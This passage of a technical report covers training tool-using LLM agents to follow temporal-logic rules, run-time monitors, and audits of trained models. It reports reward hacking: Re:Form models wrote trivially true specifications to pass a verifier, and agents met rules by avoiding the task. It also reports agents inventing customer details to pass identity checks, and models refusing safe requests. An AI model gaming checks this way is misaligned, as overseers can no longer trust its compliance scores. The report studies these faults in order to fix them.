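| Decision Transformer, avoid bombs | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% |
| Decision Transformer, avoid bombs and reach a goal | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, avoid bombs | 35.3% → 49.9% | 1.8% → 2.7% |
| Trajectory Transformer, avoid bombs and reach a goal | 1.8% → 4.7% | 1.8% → 4.7% |

These results use the best value of α, which was 0.8 in the first three rows and 0.1 in the last. The Decision Transformer did not improve with α up to 0.4. At 0.6 it avoided every bomb but never reached a goal, which satisfies G ¬bomb just as an idle support agent satisfies rules A and B. The researchers don't know why the Trajectory Transformer gained so much less. A developer would have to tune α for each model and formula. Neither of the models tested was a language model.

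### What text would require

A support agent's run poses two problems for this method. A tool call consists of many tokens, so a program would need a differentiable way to turn token probabilities into event probabilities. The call also goes to outside software, such as a payments system, which can't execute a call that is 97% refund and 3% verification and doesn't return a gradient for training.

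The size of the vocabulary is another concern. *Neuro-Symbolic Predictive Process Monitoring* (Mezini, Umili and colleagues, 2025), which developed the loss for records of business processes, warns that an automaton with an entry for every symbol may be impractical for language models. Storage is probably manageable for short rules, since six states and 50,000 tokens require 1.8 million matrix entries, far fewer than a model's billions of weights. The larger obstacles are probably that the automaton would need more states to recognise events spelled out over several tokens, and that training would have to trace gradients through every token of a long sampled conversation.

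A simpler loss from the same paper avoids sampling. Mezini and colleagues take a recorded trace and, at each step, add up the probabilities of all next events that would make a violation permanent. If this total is p, the step's loss is −log(1 − p). One of their examples has the same form as rule B. Between the refund and the notice, the only event that would break the rule for good is ending the trace. The model gives this a probability of 0.15 at one step and 0.20 at the next, so the average loss over the five steps is

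(−log 0.85 − log 0.80) / 5 ≈ 0.077

In tests on three sets of real business records, the logic losses made the predicted events more accurate and more compliant with the rules.

This version looks easier to adapt to tool calls. At each point in a logged conversation where the agent chooses a tool, a program could calculate the probability of every tool name from its tokens. If the customer is still unverified and the refund tool has a probability of 0.2, the loss is −log 0.8 ≈ 0.22, and it applies directly to the choice that would break rule A. No gradient has to pass through the payments system. However, the model trains only on situations in the logs, whereas GRPO trains it on conversations it produces itself, including those that follow from its own mistakes.

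## Combining a formal signal with human feedback

Human judges and automatic checkers make different mistakes, as the driving plans showed. Formulas over tool calls also can't distinguish a courteous refund conversation from a curt one. A developer with a reward model and a set of formulas may therefore want to train on both.

No published experiment seems to train one language model on both an LTL signal and a reward model of human preferences. AgentLTL's reward combines compliance, answer correctness and closeness to a known solution, but not human preferences. *A First-Order Logic–Based Alternative to Reward Models in RLHF* (Jiang and Zhu, 2025) replaces the reward model with a measure of logical consistency, and its logic has no temporal operators. The evidence on combining LTL with human feedback therefore comes from similar cases, such as LTL with ordinary rewards in simulated control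 tasks, and human feedback with safety rules about single answers.

A developer can combine the signals in six main ways:

| Scheme | Role of the formula | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | adds a bonus for compliance to the reward model's score | minor rules, where enough helpfulness can outweigh a breach |
| Constraint with a learned multiplier | limits the rate of violations | the tolerable rate is known, but the right weight isn't |
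| Gate | cancels the reward of a violating run | the model already complies fairly often |
| Mixed pairs | ranks some pairs in place of people | training with DPO, which takes rankings and not scores |
| Successive stages | supplies the reward for a separate round of training | a model that has already learned from human feedback |
| Enforcement at run time | blocks calls that would break a rule | actions that nobody can undo |

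### The best policy under a weighted sum

Let c(y) be 1 if output y satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't, and let λ be the weight on compliance. With the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, and leaving out the prompt to keep the notation short, training maximises

J(π) = E[r(y) + λc(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The best policy has a simple form. Writing out the averages and collecting everything under one logarithm gives

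J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp((r(y) + λc(y)) / β)) )

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it added up to 1. Let Z be its sum over all outputs, and define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp((r(y) + λc(y)) / β) / Z

Substituting π* into the previous line gives

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy. Under π*, each output's probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by an exponential factor that combines human reward and compliance.

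Suppose a customer asks the support agent for a refund, and the reference model is equally likely to do one of three things. It can verify the customer and then issue the refund (r = 1), issue the refund at once, which breaks rule A but which people like better because it's quick (r = 2), or decline the request (r = 0). With β = 1, the best policies are:

| Weight on compliance | Verify, then refund | Refund at once | Decline | Average human reward |
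|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 24.5% | 66.5% | 9.0% | 1.58 |
| λ = 2 | 57.6% | 21.2% | 21.2% | 1.00 |
| λ = 3.63 | 69.5% | 5.0% | 25.5% | 0.79 |
| hard constraint | 73.1% | 0% | 26.9% | 0.73 |

A weight of λ on the formal term multiplies the odds of a violation by e^(−λ/β). Without the formal term, those odds are about 2 to 1. Reducing the violation rate to 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, therefore requires λ = log(2 × 19) ≈ 3.6.

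The proper refund is about 2.7 times as likely as the refusal in every row. Both comply with the rule, so the formal term multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and only the human reward makes the refund more likely. Training on the formula alone would not favor the refund. Perhaps the strongest reason to keep human feedback in the objective is that it discourages vacuous compliance without a separate formula for each task, provided that the reward model scores refusals lower than useful answers.

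A fixed weight is vulnerable to errors in the reward model. If training finds a violating answer that the reward model wrongly scores at 5 instead of 2, its share at λ = 3.63 rises from 5% to 51%. The formula still detects these violations, but the bonus is too small to outweigh the inflated score.

The effect of λ is also much more abrupt when β is small. With β = 0.1 and the original rewards, the probability of the immediate refund falls from 99.3% at λ = 0.5 to 0.7% at λ = 1.5. The drop occurs around λ = 1, which is the difference in human reward between the immediate refund and the proper one. A developer who tries a few weights on this problem could easily see almost no effect at one setting and nearly complete compliance at the next.

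### A hard constraint as conditioning

A hard constraint allows only policies that never violate the formula. Let π₀ be the best policy without a formal term, the one in the first row of the table, and let p be its probability of satisfying the formula. For any policy that puts all its probability on compliant outputs,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = KL(π ‖ π₀ given compliance) + log(1/p)

The last term is fixed, so the best choice is π₀ conditioned on compliance. In the example, this removes the immediate refund and rescales the remaining probabilities from 24.5% and 9.0% to 73.1% and 26.9%. Letting λ grow without limit leads to the same policy. The constraint lowers the best achievable value of the objective by β · log(1/p), about 1.09 in the example. This reduction is small if the model trained on human feedback already complies most of the time, and large if compliant outputs are rare. If the reference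 model never produces a compliant output, no policy with a finite penalty can comply.

A developer can also condition the model trained on human feedback by running it repeatedly until an output passes the check. This needs no further training and, in the example, takes three attempts on average. Retrying works for text that nobody has seen yet, but it can't undo a transfer once the agent has sent the money, so agents need a check before each action.

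Blocking one action at a time, however, produces a different distribution of runs from conditioning on compliance. Suppose the agent starts by either looking up the order or asking for identification, with equal probability. After looking up the order, it issues an unverified refund 99% of the time, and after asking for identification, only 1% of the time. Conditioning on compliance makes the agent start with identification in 99% of runs. With a monitor that only blocks the refund, half the runs still start with the lookup, and in nearly all of those the agent attempts the refund, is blocked, and has to continue in a way it would seldom have chosen. Training can prevent this by changing how often the agent takes each first step.

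### How large a fixed weight has to be

The closest experiment with LTL formulas is in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024). The aim is to find the policies most likely to satisfy a formula and, among those, choose the one with the most ordinary reward. The objective is R + λV, where R is the discounted sum of ordinary rewards and V is a score for the formula. V comes from eventual discounting, which counts visits to accepting states and doesn't penalise the time between them.

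They prove that a fixed weight is enough if it is sufficiently large. Suppose each step's ordinary reward lies between R_min and R_max, and the policies that maximise V lead all others by at least ε. The ordinary returns of two policies can differ by at most (R_max − R_min)/(1 − γ), while choosing a policy with a lower V costs at least λε. The formula therefore takes priority whenever

λ > (R_max − R_min) / (ε(1 − γ))

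If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, then λ must exceed 2,000. The value of ε is usually unknown in advance and may be zero, so Shah and colleagues tune λ by experiment.

A large weight doesn't help if the agent never finds a run that satisfies the formula. Ordinary rewards may arrive at almost every step, while V stays at zero until the agent completes a full round of subgoals. Cycle Experience Replay (CyclER) addresses this by listing the paths through the automaton that lead to an accepting state. After each run, it measures how far the agent got along every path and rewards progress along the best one. In one example, the agent has to keep visiting red, green and yellow regions while avoiding blue. A run that reaches red and then green completes two steps of a three-step path and receives one-third for each, or two-thirds in total. Another path requires yellow and green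 at the same moment, and the run would receive only one-half on it, so CyclER uses the first. CyclER rewards each step only once until the agent reaches an accepting state, so the agent can't collect the same partial reward repeatedly.

Shah and colleagues compared CyclER with LCER, an earlier method that uses V without this shaping, in three simulated environments. FlatWorld is the task with the coloured regions. In Zones, a robot also has to keep visiting coloured areas, and in Buttons, it has to keep pressing two buttons while avoiding moving obstacles. The ordinary reward in each environment, such as small bonuses for visiting purple patches, was unrelated to the formula. The table gives average visits to an accepting state per run, with the ordinary reward in brackets.

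| Method | FlatWorld | Zones | Buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER with ordinary reward | 2.0 (45.3) | 1.8 (−27.8) | 2.6 (30.4) |
| LCER with ordinary reward | 0 (103.4) | 0 (−3.8) | 0 (118.8) |
| LCER, formula only | 0.8 (30.8) | 0 (−2.7) | 0.6 (13.2) |

The unshaped agents ignored the formula and scored very well on the ordinary reward, so a developer who looked only at that reward would have chosen them. Removing the ordinary reward let LCER make some progress in two environments, which suggests that this denser signal had been overwhelming the one from the formula. Two robustness-based rewards also produced no accepting visits in Zones or Buttons.

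In FlatWorld, raising the weight λ changed the agent's behavior abruptly. At λ = 100 and λ = 200, the agent never reached an accepting state and collected 62.7 and 69.6 points of ordinary reward. At λ = 300, it reached an accepting state twice per run, and its ordinary reward fell to 37.2. Raising λ to 400 changed little more. The ordinary reward still had some influence on agents that followed the formula. In a separate comparison, a CyclER agent trained on the formula alone made 2.2 accepting visits and collected 27.4 points, while one trained on both the formula and the ordinary reward made 2.0 visits and collected 45.3.

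Reward models score every answer, so a support agent could have the same problem as the LCER agents. It could learn a pleasant tone from its first training batches, long before it completed a difficult procedure correctly. Graded compliance scores would help for the same reason CyclER did.

### Fitting the weights to a reward model

Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI added rules to a reward model for language models in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). They broke a safety policy into propositions about an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "refuses" or "is judgmental", and a language model estimated the probability that each was true. For each type of request, rules sorted answers into ideal, less good and unacceptable. For example, if a request called for a refusal, a polite refusal ranked above a judgmental one, and both ranked above an answer with forbidden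 content.

The total reward is a weighted sum,

R_total = R_reward model + Σ wᵢφᵢ

where each φᵢ is a proposition's probability or a number calculated from several of them. Mu and colleagues learned the weights from about 6,700 prompts with four machine-written answers each. For each pair in which the rules rank answer a above answer b, the loss is

max(0, 1 + R_total(b) − R_total(a))

This loss accounts for the reward model's scores. In the refund example, the proper refund needs a compliance weight of 2 to score one point above the immediate refund, and the refusal needs a weight of 3. With β = 1, the immediate refund still has a 9% probability at a weight of 3, so ranking the responses correctly doesn't guarantee a low violation rate.

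The researchers compared three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. The first learned only from human judgements of helpfulness, the second also learned from human safety data, and the third learned from the helpfulness judgements and the rules. Human evaluators checked the results without knowing which model had written each answer.

| Training signal | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
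|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness judgements only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Plus human safety data | 100% | 84.7% |
| Plus rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules gave the best balance, though only by a small margin over the helpfulness-only model. The model trained on human safety data was the safest, but it tended to refuse harmless requests, partly because of gaps in its data. After a first training run, it refused every safe request in the test because the annotators had supplied too few examples of bad refusals, so the researchers had to repair the data and train it again. The rule-based method needed only 518 human-labelled answers, which the researchers used to tune the prompts for the grading model.

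In experiments on a smaller model, removing the reward model for safety-related prompts and using only the rules slightly increased unnecessary refusals. This agrees with the derivation above, where only human reward favours a useful answer over a compliant refusal. Adding the rules to a reward model that favoured caution reduced unnecessary refusals by 16%.

A language model judges every proposition in these rules. Grader accuracy ranged from 44% for the smallest model to 94% for the largest, so the labelling function needed a strong model. None of the rules concerns the order of events, but Mu and colleagues note that a feature can be any number calculated from the prompt and the answer. The verdict on rule A could therefore be one of the φᵢ, with its weight learned from ranked conversations in the same way.

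### Learning the multiplier during training

A developer may find it easier to set a tolerable rate of violations than to choose a weight. Training can then adjust the weight, raising it while the model exceeds the limit and lowering it once the model complies. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach to RLHF, using human judgements of harm instead of a formula.

Their crowdworkers marked each answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, then ranked the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Separating the questions raised agreement between annotators to 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% for a single overall preference. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings trained a cost model, which gives more harmful answers higher scores. An extra term in the cost model's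 loss pushes the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it, which gives the model a fixed threshold that an ordinary reward model lacks.

The language model then maximises E[r] subject to

J_C = E[cost] + d ≤ 0

where d adjusts the strictness of the limit. Training alternates between improving the language model on r − λ · cost and updating λ. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to multimodal models, gives the update as

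ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · J_C

With λ = 2 and a learning rate α of 0.1, an average cost 0.5 above the limit raises λ to 2.21, and an average cost 0.5 below the limit lowers λ to 1.81.

Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, a small model based on Meta's LLaMA, through three rounds of this training, with new human data in each round. The share of answers that crowdworkers marked as harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and human evaluators found the final model considerably more helpful than the original. In the first round, the researchers also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and even the moderate weights 1 and 2 did worse than the learned multiplier, with GPT-4 as the judge. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier has the same best policy. The learned multiplier probably did better because training found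 that weight and adjusted it as the model changed, and a finer search over fixed weights might have narrowed the gap.

A formula would make the constraint more precise. An average cost can satisfy the limit even when many answers are harmful. For example, if 90% of answers have a cost of −1 and 10% have a cost of 8, the average is −0.1. If the cost is instead 1 when a run violates the formula and 0 otherwise, the average cost is the violation rate, so E[cost] ≤ 0.05 means that at most 5% of runs violate the formula. The developer also wouldn't need a learned cost model, though the labelling function can still make mistakes.

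Yes-or-no costs may be harder to learn from, however. When Dai and colleagues replaced the cost model with the output of a safety classifier, which had no information from the harmlessness rankings, harmlessness improved much less. A compliance score that distinguishes small breaches from large ones could restore some of that information, but its average would no longer be a violation rate. λ can also grow too large when a limit is impossible to meet. If a rule requires a refund while the payments system is down, the model can't comply, so λ keeps rising until the human reward hardly matters. The developer needs a cap on λ or an exception in the formula.

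Later methods change how strictly or when the constraint applies. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one successor that replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee. The paper's own method leaves the language model's weights unchanged and trades reward against cost as the model writes. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. All of these methods address harmful content, but a limit on violations of an LTL formula would be most useful for agents that take many steps. Dai and colleagues tested only single-turn conversations and left longer ones to future work.

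### Gates and partial rankings

A gate multiplies the human reward by c, so a violating run gets a reward of 0 however much people would have liked it. With the three refund outputs and β = 1, the gate leads to the same policy as a bonus with λ = 2. The immediate refund keeps a probability of 21% because the gate lowers its score only to 0, the same as a refusal's.

Zero is also an arbitrary point on a reward model's scale. Subtracting 1.5 from all of the model's scores doesn't change its training loss, but it lowers the proper refund's score to −0.5 and the refusal's to −1.5. A gated violation still scores 0, now the highest of the three, and its probability rises to 55%. A developer who wants a gate should score violations below anything the reward model produces.

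A gate also gives GRPO no training signal when every run in a group violates the formula, a weakness it shares with any all-or-nothing reward. Scores for partial compliance avoid this, but the developer then has to decide how much weight to give each rule.

Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, avoid both problems by comparing outputs only where the checks agree. One output dominates another if it passes every check that the other passes and at least one more. For the support agent, the checks could be the two rules and whether a customer who is owed a refund receives it:

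| Trace | Rule A | Rule B | Refund issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| v r n | pass | pass | pass |
| v r | pass | fail | pass |
| r v n | fail | pass | pass |
| (empty) | pass | pass | fail |

The first trace dominates each of the others. No other pair is ranked, so nobody has to decide whether a missing notice is worse than an unverified refund.

The method, called POLPO, gives each output the score s = β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), as in DPO, and turns the scores into probabilities for complete rankings. It then maximises the total probability of all rankings that respect the known comparisons. In this example those are the six rankings that put v r n first, and their total probability is

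e^s(vrn) / (e^s(vrn) + e^s(vr) + e^s(rvn) + e^s(empty))

At the start of training every score is 0, so the probability is one-quarter and the loss, its negative logarithm, is 1.39. Without v r n, the other three traces would provide no comparison and the loss would be zero.

In a controlled test, Yamashita and colleagues trained a small policy to fill in three branches of a FizzBuzz program, which replaces multiples of certain numbers with words. Each of 60 inputs served as a separate check. They ran each method five times on each of three versions of the task, and a run succeeded once the policy had a 90% chance of writing a fully correct program. POLPO succeeded in every run, after an average of about 96,000 to 100,000 sampled programs. GRPO with a reward only for fully correct programs never succeeded within 512,000 programs. When the reward was instead the share of checks passed, GRPO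 succeeded in three of five runs on two versions and one of five on the third.

In the last of these versions, after 153,600 programs, GRPO trained on the share of passed checks passed 98.1% of them on average but had only a 0.03% chance of handling the input 33 correctly. POLPO's chance was 99.3%. A high compliance score could likewise hide one rule that an agent almost always breaks. Yamashita and colleagues also trained language models to write code and follow instructions, and they report higher rates of complete success with POLPO than with scalar rewards.

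Partial rankings become less informative as the number of checks grows. If each output independently has a one-half chance of passing each check, one output of a pair dominates the other 59% of the time with three checks but only 11% with ten. Human preferences are also hard to add to a partial ranking. If the reward model's score became a fourth column in the table, an unverified refund that people liked better would no longer rank below the proper one. The developer would have to rank outputs by the formulas first and use the human score only between outputs with the same verdicts.

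### Mixed pairs and successive stages

With DPO, the developer can put human-ranked and machine-ranked pairs into the same dataset. The proportion of each then implicitly sets the weight on compliance. With the rewards from the refund example, 73% of people would prefer the immediate refund to the proper one. If half the labels for this comparison come from people and half from a checker of rule A, 63% of the labels favor the proper refund, which corresponds to a compliance weight of about 1.55. To raise that share to 95%, the checker would have to supply 93% of the labels. A clearer procedure is to use the checker's ranking whenever exactly one output violates a rule, and to ask people only about the remaining pairs. This also avoids paying for human labels that the checker would overrule.

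*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) converts numerical rewards into preference pairs so that a single loss can use both rewards and human preferences. The agent estimates each action's long-term value from past rewards. It then compares the action it took in a given state with one it took in the most similar state in its memory, and labels the one with the higher estimated value as preferred. Human preferences between actions can go into the same loss without a separate reward model. The reward could in principle come from an automaton, though the researchers didn't test this. In six control environments, the method matched or exceeded a standard algorithm that learns directly from rewards. In a grid world with partly synthetic preferences, it outperformed methods that fit a reward model first. None of these experiments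 involved language models.

Developers can also train on the two signals one after the other. Suppose the first stage uses human feedback with penalty β₁, and the second uses the formula with penalty β₂ and takes the first stage's result as its reference model. If both stages reach their optimum, the final policy is proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β₁ + λc(y)/β₂)

This has the same form as the weighted sum, and reversing the stages gives the same result. But if the second stage uses the original π_ref as its reference model, the term r(y)/β₁ disappears, and a fully trained model would retain nothing from the human feedback. In practice, training stops before the optimum, so the model would keep some of what it learned in the first stage, but the developer couldn't predict how much.

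Separate stages suit teams that start from a model someone else has already tuned, because they can train it further without the original reward model or human data. But the second stage has no human reward to correct new problems. If the formula gives refusals a higher reward, for example, only the penalty for diverging from the reference model discourages them.

### Enforcement at run time

Even a well-trained policy can break a rule, so a developer may also want a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which makes this check while the language model is still writing the call. Developers write rules such as "before opening an order, the agent must have identified the customer who owns it". A solver tests whether the unfinished call could still comply, given the previous calls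 and the current contents of the database. If it can't, Agent-C goes back and has the model choose a different tool or argument. For commercial models that don't expose their token probabilities, it requests a new call instead. If no attempt complies, Agent-C issues an error message that has no outside effect instead of running a forbidden call.

The researchers tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. The last column counts a task only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule.

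| Model and domain | Runs within the rules, unguarded → Agent-C | Tasks completed within the rules, unguarded → Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
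| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

Agent-C's perfect compliance follows from its design, so the last column is more informative. Agent-C doubled the smaller model's rate of proper completion but added only 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points for the larger ones. A simpler rule-based monitor did slightly better with Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks (38.7%), although it allowed some violations. With that model, Agent-C took about 44% longer per task than an unguarded agent.

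Other evidence is much less encouraging. Dantas and colleagues report in their review that blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks both correct and safe in most settings. They give this finding the lowest certainty rating because it rests on one study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which also used τ-bench. The study's results don't show that blocking caused the failures. On retail tasks, GPT-OSS-20B completed 21.2% without a monitor and 21.5% with one, and the share completed safely rose from zero to 0.6%. On airline tasks, a smaller model's safe completions rose from 0.7% to 4.7%, while its overall success fell from 28.7% to 25.3%. Blocking failed to turn unsafe successes into safe ones, and the added planning and checking increased token use by a factor of 2 to 2.8.

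Differences between the monitors may explain part of the contrast with Agent-C. In the experiments by Sah and colleagues, the same language model proposed and judged the calls, and after three rejections in a row the program let the last proposal through, although this was rare. The agents also often invented customer details to get past the identity check, whereas Agent-C's solver can compare such details with the database. The two studies also used different models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the monitor.

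An agent may also need guidance on what to do after a blocked call. *MENTOR* turns a company's written procedures into LTL formulas. It then calculates which calls are unsafe at each point in a run and which bring the agent closer to meeting its obligations. If the agent tries to book a flight before checking the distance, the program blocks the booking, quotes the rule and suggests the distance check. It also stops the agent from finishing while an obligation remains open.

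Its experiments mainly measured the probability that all five attempts at a task would succeed. For Llama 3.1, this rose from zero to 76% on a set of banking tasks and to 85% on healthcare tasks. Stronger models gained less. GPT-5.4 mini improved from 62% to 77% on one group of tasks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only from 23% to 26% on retail tasks. When monitors gave no guidance, agents often repeated the same blocked call. The program checks only tool calls, and the researchers don't consider it suitable for tasks that require conversation with a person. A support agent would therefore need additional checks.

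A developer who leaves a monitor on during training has to count the calls it blocks as violations. If the compliance score covers only the calls that ran, every run satisfies the safety rules, all outputs in a GRPO group get the same score on those rules, and the model never learns to stop proposing forbidden calls.

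## Auditing the trained model: how formal rewards go wrong and how it shows

After training, a developer needs to find out how the agent earned its compliance score. A support agent that scores 0.98 may follow the rules, but it may also avoid refunds altogether or use a phrase that the notice classifier always accepts. The table lists five faults, starting with the formula and moving on to the labels, the world model and the training process.

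| Fault | Cause | Symptom | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuous satisfaction | the agent avoids the situation a rule governs | high compliance but few refunds | make the required event impossible and score the same traces again | add a rule that requires the task |
| Omitted requirement | the formula is weaker than the intention | full marks for runs that people reject | look for the worst run that passes | strengthen the formula |
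| Wrong labels | the labelling function misses or invents events | odd habits, such as duplicate notices | compare labels with human ones on new runs | take the label from a log, or correct for the error rate |
| Incomplete world model | the model excludes events that really happen | violations in use despite a proof | replay real logs through the model | add the events and repeat the proof |
| No successful runs | the task is too hard for the untrained model | the reward stays at zero | sample many runs of one task | train on worked examples first, or reward partial progress |

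### Vacuous satisfaction

Hardware engineers met this problem before reinforcement learning researchers did. By the usual definition, a system satisfies a formula φ vacuously if φ holds and has a subformula ψ that could be replaced with any other formula without making φ false. *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic* (Armoni, Fix and colleagues, 2003) reports that, in the experience of an IBM verification group, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real mistake in the design, the specification or the model of the environment.

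Nobody can try every replacement. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (2003) presents a general method that checks all the subformulas, and for each occurrence a single replacement is enough:

- false, if the occurrence is under an even number of negations;
- true, if it is under an odd number.

This produces the strictest version of the formula. In rule B, G(r → F n), the notice n is under no negation. Replacing it with false gives G(r → F false). F false never holds, so this is equivalent to G ¬r, "never issue a refund". Replacing v with false in rule A, ¬r W v, also gives G ¬r. The empty run satisfies G ¬r, so neither verification nor notice contributed to its perfect score. The run v r n violates G ¬r, so both were needed for its score.

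The developer has to choose the right subformula to replace. For a rule of the form "if a, then eventually b", the informative test replaces b. In rule B, r is under one negation, because r → F n means ¬r ∨ F n, so a test on r would replace it with true. This gives G F n, which on a finite trace means that the last step is a notice. The run v r n also satisfies G F n, so the test would mark a correct run as vacuous.

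Armoni and colleagues show that replacing a proposition with a constant also fails as a test for vacuity when the proposition occurs under both odd and even numbers of negations. The formula p → X p, for example, holds on any trace of at least two steps if p is always true or always false. Both replacements therefore pass, even though the formula depends on p. They instead let a model checker choose the value of p separately at each step, and call the formula vacuous only if it holds for every choice.

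Developers can run some of these checks before training. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* treats vacuity as a property of a set of formulas, independent of any system. If a company added G ¬r during a fraud alert, rules A and B would no longer have any effect, and a program could detect this from the formulas alone.

A trained agent needs a statistical version of the test. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* defines a vacuity score for a policy:

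V = 1 − P(the subformula was needed | the run satisfies φ)

Suppose the support agent satisfies both rules in all of 1,000 test conversations. The company owes a refund in 600 of them, but the agent issues only 450. Only those 450 conversations require a notice, so V is 0.55. An agent that issued every refund due would have a V of 0.40, because the other 400 customers were owed no refund, so only the excess of 0.15 needs explaining.

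The paper's clearest experiment uses a small grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. If the agent crosses one optional square, it must visit a reset square later. It can also avoid the optional square, which satisfies the formula vacuously because the obligation never arises. Both routes take eight moves. Agents trained with a single point for acceptance had a vacuity score 0.24 higher on average than other equally successful policies. With potential-based shaping, the score was 0.17 lower. The two rewards have the same optimal policies, but the choice of reward affected which of those policies the agents learned. In a taxi task, every trained agent avoided the event that would have triggered a maintenance rule, whatever its reward, so satisfying the rule was not evidence that training on it had worked.

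To repair the support agent's rules, let e mean that a customer who is due a refund has asked for one, and add

G(e → F r)

An idle run now fails when the customer is due a refund and still passes when the customer only asks about opening hours, so the developer no longer needs a separate formula for each kind of conversation. However, the agent might also avoid triggering the new rule. If the labelling function sets e only after the agent looks up the order, the agent can satisfy the rule by never looking it up. The label should therefore come from the order database and the customer's request, not from the agent's actions. The rule also needs an exception for customers who fail the identity check, because otherwise it conflicts with rule A.

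Retraining an agent without a rule can give a misleading picture of whether the rule shaped its behavior. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* proves that if a policy satisfies a strong formula with certainty, it also earns the maximum reward under any weaker version. The run v r n, for instance, is optimal with or without rule B. A difference between the two trained agents may therefore reflect only which of several equally good policies each one found. Training agents on conflicting formulas gives a clearer answer. When one group of agents had to visit a certain square and another had to avoid it, all 50 agents in each group learned their group's rule.

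### A formula that omits what was meant

People misread and miswrite formulas, as the survey experiments showed, and they also forget requirements that seem too obvious to mention. The repaired rules still give full reward to an agent that verifies the customer, refunds one cent and sends a notice, because the proposition r means only that a refund occurred. Adding the amount to the proposition fixes this, but someone has to notice the problem first. To find such problems, a reviewer can look for the worst conversation that passes, or a program can list the shortest accepted traces so that the manager of the refund desk can mark the unacceptable ones.

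Models in training find such gaps quickly, as Tan's Dafny models and the ticket-changing agent of Vissa and colleagues did. The best measurements come from *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen models to write specifications for existing Dafny programs. A specification consists mainly of preconditions, which describe the permitted inputs, and postconditions, which describe the output. The verifier accepts a specification if it can prove that the program meets it.

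The models were trained first on worked examples and then with GRPO. One version of the reward depended only on valid syntax and acceptance by the verifier. Each table cell gives the share of specifications that the verifier accepted, followed by the share at least as strong as a reference specification.

| Model size (parameters) | Before reinforcement learning | Verification reward | With subset reward |
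|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.6% / 18.0% | 92.8% / 20.7% | 65.8% / 30.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 41.6% / 22.1% | 86.0% / 27.0% | 72.4% / 40.4% |
| 3 billion | 48.0% / 26.6% | 85.2% / 30.7% | 75.0% / 44.7% |
| 7 billion | 53.3% / 27.9% | 89.1% / 30.7% | 78.1% / 49.8% |
| 14 billion | 62.9% / 34.2% | 92.6% / 37.3% | 85.9% / 55.3% |

With the verification reward, the smallest model's acceptance rate nearly tripled, but its share of strong specifications rose by less than three percentage points. The ratio of strong to accepted specifications fell from 54% to 22%. The models had learned to leave out anything hard to prove and to add statements that are always true, such as "500 <= 5000". In one program that searches a grid for a princess, the reference postcondition required the returned position to contain her. The model trained on verification alone wrote a postcondition requiring only that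 the coordinates lie between −1 and the size of the grid.

The remedy was an additional reward, the subset reward, for specifications at least as strong as the reference. With P for preconditions and Q for postconditions, the verifier checks two implications:

P_ref → P_new

P_ref → (Q_new → Q_ref)

The new specification must allow every input that the reference allows, and it must guarantee at least as much about the output for those inputs. "500 <= 5000" fails because it implies nothing about the output. The subset reward lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's acceptance by about seven points and raised its strength by 18 points. In the grid program, the trained model covered a case missing from the reference, a grid with no princess.

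This remedy needs a reference for every program, and Yan and colleagues obtained theirs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the reference is weak, a weak specification can still earn the reward. The same comparison works for LTL when a language model drafts the rules. A program can check whether any trace satisfies the draft but violates a trusted formula. This check does not detect a missing requirement if the trusted formula omits it too.

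### Wrong labels

In 2020, Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledged that their reward machines assumed perfect event detectors, which they called unrealistic for many real problems. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of notices and has no false positives. It then labels 5% of correct v r n runs as v r, which violates rule B. With an all-or-nothing reward for rules A and B, the correct run earns 0.95 on average and the idle run earns 1. The labelling error alone makes doing nothing the better policy, unless the reward also requires the agent to complete the task.

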